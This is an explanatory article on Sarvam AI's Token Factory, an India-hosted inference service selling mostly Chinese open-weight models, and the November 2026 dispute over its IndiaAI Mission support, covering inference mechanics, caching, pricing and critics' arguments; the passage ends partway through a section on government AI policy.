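# Sarvam AI's Token Factory and the dispute over hosting Chinese models in India

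## Sarvam, the IndiaAI Mission and the events of November 2026

Token Factory is a commercial service that Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, opened to developers and companies in the week of 16 November 2026. It runs AI models on chips in India and sells access to them through a single interface. Most of the models it offered at launch came from Chinese laboratories. This caused a dispute because Sarvam had trained its own largest model on computing that the government subsidised under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme for building Indian AI. Critics asked why a company with that history was selling DeepSeek. Sarvam's founders answered that private investors had paid for the chips behind the new service, and that hosting the models in India keeps Indian data in the country. On 25 November the top civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which oversees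 the mission, told reporters that the government saw no misuse of its support.

### Running a model and calling its maker

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the model repeatedly predicts text, and the training program adjusts the numbers when the prediction is wrong. For a large model, this takes weeks or months on many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the world's AI computing. After training, anyone who has the file can load it onto GPUs and use it to generate answers. This is called inference, and it is the service Token Factory sells. The "105B" in the name of Sarvam's largest model means that it has 105 billion parameters.

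Models read prompts and write replies in tokens, small units of text that are often a word or part of one. The model produces its reply one token at a time, and customers pay by the number of tokens processed (Business Standard, *Explained*, 2026). The customer's software sends a prompt and the name of a model through an application programming interface (API) and receives text back. Customers don't have to buy GPUs or know much about them.

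Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models secret, so anyone who wants to use those models has to go through the maker or a cloud company the maker has approved. Other companies, including Sarvam, release open-weight models, whose weights are published. In its release post for the 30B and 105B models, Sarvam points developers to downloads on AIKosh, an Indian government repository, and on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models. CIOL, an Indian technology publication, reports that both models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. A company in Hangzhou could therefore host Sarvam's models and charge for them, much as Sarvam now does with DeepSeek's.

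Suppose an Indian bank wants DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to summarise its loan files. If it uses DeepSeek's own API, the files go to servers that DeepSeek controls. DeepSeek sets the price and decides how long to keep the data, and either DeepSeek or a government with power over it can cut the bank off. If the bank buys the same model from Token Factory, the files go to Sarvam's machines, which run a downloaded copy of the weights. DeepSeek is not involved and has no technical means of recalling that copy, but the bank must trust Sarvam with its files.

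The numbers in the file are the same either way, though. The model keeps whatever DeepSeek put into it during training, including the flaws, and there will be a better version only if DeepSeek chooses to build and publish one. Much of the November argument is about how much these facts matter compared with those in the previous paragraph.

The business is ordinary. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) points out that Together AI, Fireworks AI and OpenRouter already sell access to other people's models in this way. Sarvam differed from these companies in its history.

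### How Sarvam became India's AI champion

Pratyush Kumar and Vivek Raghavan founded Sarvam, whose name is Sanskrit for "everything", in August 2023. Kumar left IIT Madras, one of India's leading engineering institutes, and Raghavan gave up advisory work, according to Junior VC's *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India’s Intelligence Infrastructure?*, a profile on a venture-capital blog. According to the profile, India had many teams adapting foreign models or building products on them, but no well-funded laboratory training base models on Indian data.

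The government was moving toward a similar view. In 2024 it had approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.2 billion). The mission is meant to give India its own computing capacity, AI models and skilled people. It supports model-building mainly through a subsidy, paying part of the bill when selected Indian developers rent GPUs from private cloud companies.

In January 2025, ten days after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model, MeitY called for proposals to build Indian foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build on. DeepLearning.AI's *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports that several Indian AI leaders said DeepSeek had inspired them, and credits DeepSeek with building a leading model for far less than its international competitors spent. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, the first startup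 it selected under the mission, according to NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*. By July 2026 the government had picked 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones, as the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told Parliament, according to the news agency ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

Sarvam-M was Sarvam's first language model after its selection. It came out on 23 May 2025 and was based on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, according to NVIDIA's model catalogue entry *sarvamai / sarvam-m*. Sarvam trained Mistral's finished weights further for Indian languages and for reasoning. This is a quick and respectable way to get a useful model, but the original maker still does most of the expensive training and makes most of the decisions about what goes into it.

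Sarvam trained its next two models, 30B and 105B, from scratch, starting from random numbers instead of another company's weights. It showed them at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and published the weights in March. The smaller one is for live conversation and can take in 32,000 tokens at a time, according to India Science and Technology's *Sarvam AI Unveils Indigenous Multilingual Foundation Models at India AI Impact Summit*, an article on a government portal. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Training them still depended on American chips. CIOL reports that it ran on GPUs provided under the mission, with data-centre support from the Indian company Yotta and technical help from Nvidia.

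Around the summit, the company and the state presented this work as a matter of national independence. PIB, the government's press office, wrote that Sarvam "is reducing reliance on foreign AI systems". In a speech that ThePrint reported, Raghavan said that "sovereignty matters much more in AI than building the biggest models". Kumar put it more sharply in June, after US export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. His advice to India became the headline of Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026). Critics in November could therefore judge Sarvam by a standard its own founders had set.

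Investors valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard as *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* gives the same valuation for a $300 million funding round. The Indian IT services company HCLTech led that round, as Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026) reported in June. The amount raised is relevant because Sarvam later had to show that it had bought its chips with private money.

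### The launch and the row

In July 2026, Sarvam announced an India-hosted inference platform and a plan for a model of more than a trillion parameters, Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. The platform drew much less anger then than its catalogue did four months later.

By then Sarvam's ties to the state had grown closer. In late October it signed a five-year agreement with the Defence Ministry to build AI applications for the armed forces, covering operations, training and decision support, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). On 9 November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to put Indian models first and avoid foreign companies' frontier systems.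 Sarvam, which stood to gain from any such rule, was selling DeepSeek about a week later.

The main events of the following days were these:

- 16 or 17 November: Sarvam opened Token Factory. Bordoloi gives Monday the 16th as the launch date, while Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) dates the company's blog post to Tuesday the 17th. Complaints on social media followed within days.
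- 19 November: Bloomberg reported the backlash and interviewed both founders. "We haven't changed our motto," Kumar said. Raghavan said that private money had paid for all of the service's chips.
- 22 November: Sarvam released an upgrade of its own model, Sarvam-105B-1711. On the company's benchmarks it performed about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at less than a fifth of the price, according to Faisal (2026), in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*.
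- 23 November: The news agency PTI reported Kumar's fuller reply to the critics, which ran as Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026). He said that Sarvam had used the mission's subsidy to train the 105B model, and that the money had gone to the cloud companies supplying the GPUs.
- 24 November: Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, called the questions about Sarvam legitimate and turned most of their criticism on the government's AI policy.
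- 25 November: S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, said that the ministry did not see "any misuse" of the mission's support, a judgement he based partly on what Sarvam had told it. The ANI report of his remarks ran as webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026).

Krishnan added that the government was still supporting Sarvam's work towards a trillion-parameter model. As of early December 2026, his statement appears to be the government's latest public comment on the dispute, and no political party seems to have formally raised the matter.

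Bordoloi counted eight models at launch, six of them Chinese and only one Sarvam's own. Business Standard's explainer of 20 November lists seven: Sarvam 105B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and five Chinese models (two versions of DeepSeek, two of Z.ai's GLM, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro). Adding Alibaba's Qwen, which Bordoloi includes, gives his totals. Sarvam's documentation also lists Qwen, along with a few more specialised models, including a version of Sarvam 105B for live dialogue. Counting the specialised models lowers the Chinese share slightly, but most of the general-purpose models are still Chinese.

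Sarvam wrote in a blog post, cited by Bloomberg, that it was already serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone. That volume in launch week suggests that large customers were using the system before it opened to the public. Kumar has also said that India consumes "a few trillion" tokens a day and imports most of them. If "a few" means three and Sarvam's customers are mainly Indian, this one Chinese model on Sarvam's chips was handling about 15% of the country's use. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because both figures come from the company and Kumar's is very rough. Even so, the volume suggests that Chinese models were a substantial part of Sarvam's service.

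On 17 November, the day of the blog post, Raghavan told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India risked becoming a "digital colony" if it went on renting foreign AI. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this to colonial India exporting cotton and importing cloth. The timing would look hypocritical to a critic. Raghavan has a partial reply, because Token Factory does address the export of data. A prompt that Sarvam processes in India does not go to the model's maker, but the intelligence in DeepSeek's weights is still imported.

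The upgrade of 22 November showed that Sarvam was still building its own models while selling other companies', which some critics had doubted, but it did not settle the dispute either. Kumar himself placed the new model in the "Flash-Lite class", the cheap and fast end of Google's range. For now, Indian customers who want a stronger open-weight model for difficult coding or long tasks will mostly choose a Chinese one.

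### The four points in dispute

Critics say that state support has ended up helping a company sell Chinese models. Sarvam and MeitY say that the subsidy paid for training Indian models and that the service runs on separate, privately funded chips. The two sides also disagree about whether running a foreign model on Indian soil gives India real independence when the next version depends on a laboratory abroad. Sarvam stresses that customers' data stays in India, while critics worry about what a model trained in China might do once it is running in India. Sarvam expects income from Token Factory to help pay for its own larger models, but critics fear that cheap Chinese models will take the customers those models need.

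## What Token Factory offers and how it works

Token Factory offers eight general-purpose models, which can answer questions, write code and summarise documents. The table below lists them with their makers. The access details come from Sarvam AI's *Open-Weight Models*, the documentation page where developers choose a model. A model's context window is the most text it can handle in one request, including both the prompt and the answer.

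| Model | Maker | Country | Access | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | India | Any API key | 128,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | Any API key | 1 million |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | Any API key | 1 million |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | China | Any API key | 1 million |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | United States | Any API key | 256,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | By arrangement | 1 million |
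| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | By arrangement | 1 million |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | By arrangement | 256,000 |

Sarvam's own model, Sarvam 105B, has the smallest context window of the eight, at 128,000 tokens. That is enough for an English book of about 300 pages, but a customer with a larger codebase or a longer set of contracts has to split the text or choose a foreign model. Sarvam 105B also accepts only text, while five of the others accept images.

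Anyone with a Sarvam account and an API key can call the first five models immediately. Sarvam keeps these "serverless" models running, and customers pay for tokens without reserving machines. The other three are on "provisioned throughput". A customer has to tell Sarvam which model it wants and how much volume it expects, then wait for Sarvam to set up capacity and enable the model for its organisation. Until then, a request to Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen 3.8 27B returns the same error as a request to a model that doesn't exist.

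Very large models tie up many GPUs even when nobody is using them, so it makes sense for a host to ask about demand first. That doesn't explain why the provisioned throughput group also includes Qwen, one of the smallest models in the table. "Provisioned throughput" is also partly a new name for an old arrangement. Sarvam moved the models it had labelled "beta" into this group and wrote in its changelog that "access works as before". Chinese laboratories made most of the models in the catalogue, but only three of the five a developer can try without asking.

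The other four models in the catalogue are specialised. Sarvam 105B Conversations is a version of the company's main model for voice agents. Sarvam Prism and Clef choose between options the customer supplies and give a probability for each. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 turns text into lists of numbers that search software can compare.

### The restricted beta of August 2026

Sarvam began serving a Chinese model about three months before the November launch. In its August changelog, Sarvam AI (2026) introduced GLM-5.2 and Gemma 4 31B on a new part of its API. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to *FW-GLM-5.2*, an entry in Microsoft's model catalogue. It is about seven times the size of Sarvam 105B. Few people could use it, because Sarvam accepted requests only from API keys it had approved.

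The August documentation also steered customers away from the two foreign models. Sarvam AI's *Open-Source Models* said that "in most cases the answer is a Sarvam model" and recommended Sarvam 105B for Indian languages and for the "highest quality reasoning or agentic work" (agentic tasks are those in which a model takes many steps on its own). It suggested GLM-5.2 for customers who needed a longer context window or wanted to see the model's reasoning.

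By early September DeepSeek V4 Flash was available on the same restricted terms. According to its page, Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, the company managed log-ins, billing, rate limits and availability but did not "tune or evaluate" the model. Sarvam had published no benchmarks for it. This arrangement is normal for a hosting company, but customers have to find out for themselves how well DeepSeek handles, for example, Indian tax law.

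Sarvam later opened the successor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to every API key. It now recommends the Chinese model GLM-5.3 for coding and agents, describing it as "the strongest reasoning", and Sarvam 105B for Indian languages. In August, it had recommended its own model for hard reasoning problems. The new advice is candid and fits Kumar's description of the upgraded 105B as a model in the Flash-Lite class. The November launch made the service larger and much easier to access, but Sarvam was already hosting Chinese models. By April, its home page was already advertising "a token factory".

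The catalogue also changes quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro has replaced Kimi K3, and Sarvam has withdrawn two MiMo models from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. Customers who had built products on a removed model had to switch to another model or another host, even though the weights were still available.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose the Indian bank that wants DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to summarise loan files sends 100,000 tokens in each request. The first 90,000 are the bank's lending rules and instructions, which are the same every time, and the last 10,000 are one customer's file. The model replies with a 2,000-token summary.

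The bank's software sends this prompt through an API that follows OpenAI's format. If the bank has already written its software for OpenAI, it can keep most of the code and change the address, key and model name. Moving from DeepSeek to Sarvam 105B later means changing one line. Leaving Sarvam for another host is almost as easy. Sarvam is also trying to attract customers from other hosts, and Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* points to migration guides for customers of OpenRouter, Fireworks AI and Together AI.

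Sarvam describes three layers between the request and the reply, which Business Standard lists as a control plane, an inference engine and a cache. All three run in India.

The control plane is the software that manages requests, routes them to suitable machines and adjusts capacity as demand changes. A service like this also has to check that customers have credit and are within their limits. According to Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*, a pay-as-you-go customer can send 50 requests a minute to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 60 to Sarvam 105B. On the Growth plan, which costs ₹49,999 a month, the limit rises to 1,000 a minute for DeepSeek but only 300 for Sarvam 105B. Sarvam attributes the lower figure to the model's "compute requirements". That is an odd reason, since customers on the same plan can send 1,000 requests a minute to GLM-5.3, whose predecessor was seven times as large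 as Sarvam 105B. Perhaps Sarvam has assigned fewer GPUs to its own model.

The inference engine runs the model in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and computes sets of numbers called keys and values for every token. The engine keeps these in the GPU's memory because the model uses them to process later tokens. In the second stage, called decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, using the stored keys and values and adding new ones at each step.

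The two stages strain different parts of a chip, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 31 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 62 gigabytes of weights. One H100, a GPU that NVIDIA says Sarvam has used for its own models, can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it needs about 18.5 milliseconds to read all the weights once. If the model uses every parameter for each token, the arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.06 milliseconds, because it requires about two operations per parameter and the chip can do almost a thousand trillion operations a second.

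During decode, the chip has to read all the weights again for each new token, because the model cannot start on the next token until it has finished the last. With a single user, the chip spends nearly all its time reading from memory, so memory bandwidth limits it to about 54 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is.

In prefill, the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can read the weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens. For 10,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes at least 0.6 seconds, more than thirty times as long as reading the weights, so computation limits the speed. The models in Token Factory differ from this example in size, and some, like Sarvam 105B, use only part of the network for each token, but the imbalance between the stages remains.

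Hosts reduce the waste in decode by batching, which means producing the next token for many users at once, so the chip reads the weights only once for all of them. *Multi-Engine LLM Inferencing Platform*, an engineering article from the Indian online retailer Meesho, explains that GPUs may be underused without batching. Batch size is limited because each user's keys and values also take up memory, and the chip has to read those too.

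According to Business Standard, Sarvam's engine separates prefill from decode. In large services, this usually means giving each stage its own group of GPUs. If both stages share the same chips, one customer's 100,000-token prompt can freeze other customers' answers partway through. Separate groups prevent this and let the operator add prefill machines when prompts get longer and decode machines when answers do. However, the prefill machine must copy its keys and values over a fast network to the decode machine. For a small service with short prompts, this copying can outweigh the benefits of separation.

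Sarvam's remaining layer, the cache, shortens prefill. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the bank's 90,000 tokens of rules produce the same keys and values in every request. A host that has stored them only has to process the 10,000 new tokens. In the example above, this would cut the arithmetic for prefill from more than six seconds to less than one, not counting the extra work of attention over such a long text. At the volume that Sarvam reports for this model, reusing even part of that work would free many GPUs.

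The saving depends on where the repeated text appears in the prompt. *Prompt caching*, documentation from SambaNova, an American AI chip company that also hosts models, says that any change to the opening of a prompt, such as inserting a message before it, starts a new cache entry. The cache therefore works if the bank puts the borrower's name below its rules, but not if it puts the name above them, because every request would then begin differently.

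The savings from caching also depend on routing. On SambaNova's service each machine has its own cache, so a repeated prompt saves nothing if it reaches a machine that hasn't processed it before. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, OpenAI sends a request to a server that has already processed the same opening, and caching can cut the wait for the first token by up to 80%. Sarvam's control plane presumably routes requests in a similar way.

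Those figures and rules describe other companies' services. Sarvam's price list shows that it caches prompts, but its model pages don't specify a minimum length for cached text, how long the cache lasts, or which chips and serving software it uses. When NVIDIA and Sarvam engineers first analysed the performance of Sarvam 30B, they chose SGLang, an inference engine that stores keys and values in a branching tree so that prompts with the same opening can share one stored copy. Sarvam's engineers therefore had experience with this technique before Token Factory opened, though the service may use different software.

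### Prices and the worked request

Sarvam charges three prices for each model: one for input it has to process, a much lower one for input already in the cache, and one for output. The table gives Sarvam's list prices in rupees per million tokens, before tax. The last two columns show what the bank's request would cost, first with 90,000 tokens cached and then with none.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Request with cache | Request without cache |
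|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B (introductory) | ₹10 | ₹0.25 | ₹25 | ₹0.17 | ₹1.05 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (introductory) | ₹14 | ₹0.25 | ₹55 | ₹0.27 | ₹1.51 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | ₹13.5 | ₹2.5 | ₹45 | ₹0.45 | ₹1.44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Interactive | ₹25 | ₹0.5 | ₹105 | ₹0.51 | ₹2.71 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | ₹18 | ₹5 | ₹230 | ₹1.09 | ₹2.26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | ₹35 | ₹10 | ₹90 | ₹1.43 | ₹3.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | ₹115 | ₹4 | ₹350 | ₹2.21 | ₹12.20 |
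| GLM-5.3 | ₹126 | ₹20 | ₹390 | ₹3.84 | ₹13.38 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | ₹200 | ₹20 | ₹950 | ₹5.70 | ₹21.90 |

For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the 10,000 new tokens cost ₹0.14, the 90,000 cached tokens about ₹0.02 and the 2,000 output tokens ₹0.11, for a total of about ₹0.27. The lending rules make up 90% of the prompt but only 8% of the bill. Without caching, the input would cost ₹1.40 and the total would be ₹1.51.

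A 90% share of cached tokens is high but realistic for work like this. SambaNova reports that hit rates on its service typically exceed 90% under sustained traffic, once its machines have processed the same opening a few times. The bank would pay the full price for its first request and the lower price for later ones. Ten loan files would cost about ₹4 with caching, compared with ₹15 without it.

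Caching can also change which model is cheapest. Sarvam AI recommends GLM-5.3 Flash to customers who want the cheapest open-weight model for chat, and it costs slightly less than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when nothing is cached. But GLM's cached input costs ten times as much as DeepSeek's. For a request of this size, DeepSeek becomes cheaper once about a quarter of the prompt is cached.

Sarvam's discounts on cached text vary widely by model. It charges less than 2% of the normal input price for cached tokens on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but 29% on Gemma 4, so a customer who repeatedly sends the same long document saves much less with Gemma. Mistral charges 10%, according to Mistral AI's *Prompt caching*, and OpenAI charges as little as 5%.

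Sarvam's own model, Sarvam 105B, is cheaper than every Chinese model the company hosts. The bank's request costs about a third less on Sarvam 105B than on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.3 costs 14 times as much as DeepSeek, but Sarvam recommends it for difficult coding, so customers who choose it are paying for its ability.

These comparisons understate the cost of models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, because Sarvam bills reasoning as output. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses a high reasoning setting by default. If it wrote 8,000 tokens of reasoning before the summary, the bill would rise from ₹0.27 to ₹0.71. The same amount of reasoning would raise the bill for GLM-5.3, on which customers cannot turn reasoning off, from ₹3.84 to ₹6.96. Models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, especially in Indian scripts, so a bank that works in Tamil would have to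 test the models on its own documents before relying on these figures.

The two lowest bills in the table are based on introductory prices, which Sarvam AI offers until the end of 2026 on the standard version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and both chat versions of Sarvam 105B. Later prices may be closer to those in the beta. In early September, Sarvam AI charged ₹19.8 for input, ₹0.63 for cached input and ₹59.4 for output on DeepSeek V4 Flash. At those prices, the bank's request would cost ₹0.37, over a third more than now but still very little.

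The price of Sarvam 105B has fallen much faster. Kanchwala reported that in July the company priced it at $0.80 per million "blended" tokens, an average over input and output. Even at ₹80 to the dollar, a stronger rupee than in recent years, that is ₹64. Sarvam now charges at most ₹25 per million tokens for either input or output, so the price has fallen by more than 60% whatever mix of the two it used for the average.

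Sarvam appears to have set its older GLM prices by converting a price list in dollars instead of starting from the cost of its own GPUs, though this is only an inference from the arithmetic. In September it charged ₹128.1 for input, ₹23.79 for cached input and ₹402.6 for output on GLM-5.2. Sarvam AI's *GLM-5.3* lists prices of ₹126, ₹23.4 and ₹396 for GLM-5.3 while it was in beta. Dollar prices of $1.40, $0.26 and $4.40 produce the first set at ₹91.5 to the dollar and the second at ₹90. Sarvam has since cut the prices for cached input and output to the round numbers in the table.

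### Two speeds for one model

Sarvam sells DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at two speeds. Sarvam says the standard version produces about 80 tokens a second and the "interactive" version more than 200. Both work with any API key and accept the same kinds of input. The bank's 2,000-token summary would take about 25 seconds on the standard version, with the request costing ₹0.27, and less than 10 seconds on the interactive version, at ₹0.51. If the model first wrote 8,000 tokens of reasoning, the summary would begin after 100 seconds on the standard version and about 40 on the interactive one. A customer waiting for a reply in a chat window would notice the difference, but a bank that processes its files overnight has no reason to pay for the extra speed.

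Sarvam doesn't explain how it makes the interactive version faster. Hosts usually do it by putting fewer users in each batch or by spreading the model over more GPUs. Either way, each GPU produces fewer tokens per hour, which would explain why the price is nearly twice as high.

The speeds are Sarvam's own figures. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the performance of AI services, listed only Sarvam 105B on its *Sarvam* page in late November. Customers would have to measure for themselves how fast DeepSeek runs on Sarvam's machines at busy times.

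## The critics' case against Sarvam and against the policy behind it

People who objected to Token Factory made two different complaints, often together. The first is against Sarvam, for taking public support to build Indian models and now selling Chinese ones. The second is against the government, which put most of its computing subsidy behind a few model builders and, in the critics' view, did little to grow an industry around them. The two complaints call for nearly opposite remedies. Anyone who thinks Sarvam strayed will want the government to hold it more tightly to its purpose, while the critics of the policy want founders to have more freedom to change course.

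### The charge that Sarvam strayed

The complaint against the company has hardly any named holders. Bloomberg's report, which Business Standard carried, mentions "a rash of comments online" and names none of the people who wrote them. The nearest thing to a signed version comes from Bordoloi, who mostly defends Sarvam. He gives the critics half a point: Sarvam has had a lot of government money, so "in a way" the public is subsidising GPUs that mainly host Chinese models. (Sarvam denies this.)

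Nobody seems to have published the argument in full, but it isn't hard to assemble:

1. Sarvam won public support, and a great deal of public standing, as a builder of Indian models.
2. Reselling other laboratories' models does not make India better at building its own.
3. China is a strategic rival of India as well as a foreign supplier, so a company that spreads Chinese models through Indian business may do harm as well as failing to do good.

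If the critics are right, Sarvam is using public support for something that doesn't serve the purpose of that support and may work against that purpose.

Sarvam's main reply is about who paid for the chips, but even if investors bought every GPU behind Token Factory, the company's standing also rests on endorsements that investors didn't provide. In February Amit Shah, India's home minister, held Sarvam up as proof that the future belongs to India, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). The same document lists Sarvam's work for the authority that runs Aadhaar, the national identity system, and its plans for AI data centres with the states of Odisha and Tamil Nadu. A month later the company was on the cover of Business Today for *The Sarvam Moment* (2026), a story about "India's first sovereign model". A bank choosing a host for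 DeepSeek might well prefer a firm with this record, and might take its name as a sign that somebody had vetted the model. But in September Sarvam's documentation stated that the company did not evaluate the version of DeepSeek it was then hosting.

The government's statement of 25 November doesn't address this point either. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), in Hindi, reports the government's position that its help was for building Indian models and that the company's commercial services are separate. That answers an accusation about money, but a reputation can't be divided in the same way, and it will help Sarvam sell anything it offers. Yet nobody minds that Sarvam's reputation helps it sell video dubbing, so the complaint has force only if selling Chinese models is bad for Indian AI in a way that dubbing isn't.

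The critics are mostly right that reselling models doesn't build the ability to make them. Hosting very large models does teach Sarvam's engineers to run them cheaply, a skill they can use on the company's own models, but it doesn't teach them how to assemble training data, design a network or keep a training run going for months. Critics can also argue that work on DeepSeek takes engineers' time away from Sarvam 105B. There is little evidence that this has slowed Sarvam down, however, as it released the upgraded 105B within a week of opening Token Factory.

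The critics' objection depends more on China than it first appears to. Token Factory also hosts Google's Gemma, another foreign model, but the reported backlash was not about Gemma. The difference is that Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in June 2020, leaving 20 Indians dead, and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps the same month. Sarvam had also signed its agreement with the Defence Ministry only about three weeks before the launch. There is no sign that the armed forces will use a Chinese model as a result, but it's easy to see why people who had just read about the defence agreement disliked the launch.

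Critics who object to China as a rival may have different concerns, though, and not all of them count against Sarvam. If they fear that Beijing will cut India off, a downloaded copy of DeepSeek is safer than an American service that Washington can switch off, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. The fear that something is hidden in the weights raises a security question that needs technical evidence. Critics may also think that Indian companies shouldn't help Chinese laboratories win users and prestige. Facts about the servers won't change that view, which may have motivated many of the angriest comments.

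### What Sarvam and the government had promised

The charge looks strongest beside the earlier publicity. The Press Information Bureau credited Sarvam with reducing reliance on foreign AI and described its platform as having "everything developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India". Sarvam makes almost the same claim on its web page *India's Full-Stack Sovereign AI Platform*, next to the slogan "Sovereign by design". The page advertised a discount until 12 November, so the company was still making the claim shortly before the launch.

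The claim was no longer literally true. Sarvam deploys DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in India and decides which customers may use it, but a Chinese company developed the model. The word "everything" had been wrong since the restricted beta in August.

Both documents also contain evidence for the defence. The Press Information Bureau describes one Sarvam product for offices as working with "any model, data source, or infrastructure". Sarvam calls Arya, its workflow software for large companies, "model-agnostic", meaning customers can use a model from any maker. The government was therefore praising Sarvam for reducing India's reliance on foreign AI while promoting a Sarvam product that could run on foreign models.

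Kumar had never promised only to build models, either. Answering earlier criticism in an interview with Mint, he called government funding "just incidental" and said it would not define Sarvam's way forward, which was to become a "full-stack" company that works at every level from models to finished products. In August, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) described a strategy that combined models trained from scratch in India with an inference platform. Anyone who followed the company closely had reason to expect something like Token Factory. But when ministers praised Sarvam at a summit, it was not for an inference platform. And if public support was incidental to Sarvam, a critic can fairly ask why it should be treated as a national champion.

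Soon after the government chose Sarvam in 2025, The Morning Context's *Should Sarvam AI open-source its models after getting government support?* quoted a complaint that DeepSeek had released an open model with private funds, while the state was giving Sarvam public money without asking it to do the same. Sarvam has since met that demand by publishing the weights of both models it trained from scratch. The critics of November 2026 want Sarvam to be a certain kind of company, a demand that is harder to satisfy and much harder to check.

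### The "digital colony" speech

Critics favour Raghavan's keynote of 17 November as evidence because of its timing, but he had been using the phrase "digital colony" for a while. Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026) reported the same warning on 31 October, when Sarvam was already hosting Chinese models for selected customers. So he did not change his mind between the speech and the product. If his warning conflicts with hosting Chinese models, it had done so for months.

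Most of the speech, as Business Standard reported it, describes a loop. When an Indian user types a question into a foreign AI system, the data leaves the country. The foreign company trains on it, its models get better, and more Indians use them. He gave ChatGPT as an example, saying many people are proud that India is its largest user, "but that is not a good thing."

Token Factory breaks this loop at the first step, since DeepSeek can't train its next model on prompts it never receives. So the product handles data as the speaker asked.

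In the second half of the speech, however, the danger comes from "renting the stack rather than building sovereign models", according to the newspaper's summary. The comparison with the colonial cotton trade only works if building matters. Colonial India lost more than its raw cotton, because the mills that turned it into cloth were in Lancashire, along with the skills and most of the profit. A country that kept its cotton but went on importing cloth would still have no mills, and the AI equivalent of a mill is the laboratory that trains the model.

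Sarvam could answer that DeepSeek publishes its weights for free and that Sarvam's customers pay Sarvam. But free imports are even worse for a domestic producer than cheap ones, as Raghavan himself argued nine months earlier. In a February interview with Business Today (2026), he said that in any other industry, spending billions on something and then giving it away "would be considered dumping", and that there should be "some policy response". He was talking about AI services that big technology companies offer to users for little or nothing, and Sarvam does charge for its tokens. Still, a laboratory that spends heavily on training a model and then publishes the weights for free fits his description fairly well.

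So the speech does not contradict the product. It would if Sarvam had stopped training models or if hosting DeepSeek left Indian models without customers, but Sarvam says hosting will help pay for Indian models. Raghavan's remark about dumping is harder to reconcile with Token Factory, because he was concerned about the effect of free foreign AI on Indian AI builders, and keeping data in India doesn't reduce that effect.

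### Champions without an industry

The other complaint, about the policy, comes from Srinath Sridharan, a corporate adviser, and Anand Venkatanarayanan, a security and digital policy researcher. They agree that a company that takes public support must answer for the capabilities it was expected to develop, but they think it is more important to ask what kind of policy led India's best-known AI company to make this choice. The government has selected a few firms and given them scarce GPUs at a discount. They argue that an industry also needs chips, software libraries, data banks, security products, applications and inference services, as well as many small companies trying things and failing.

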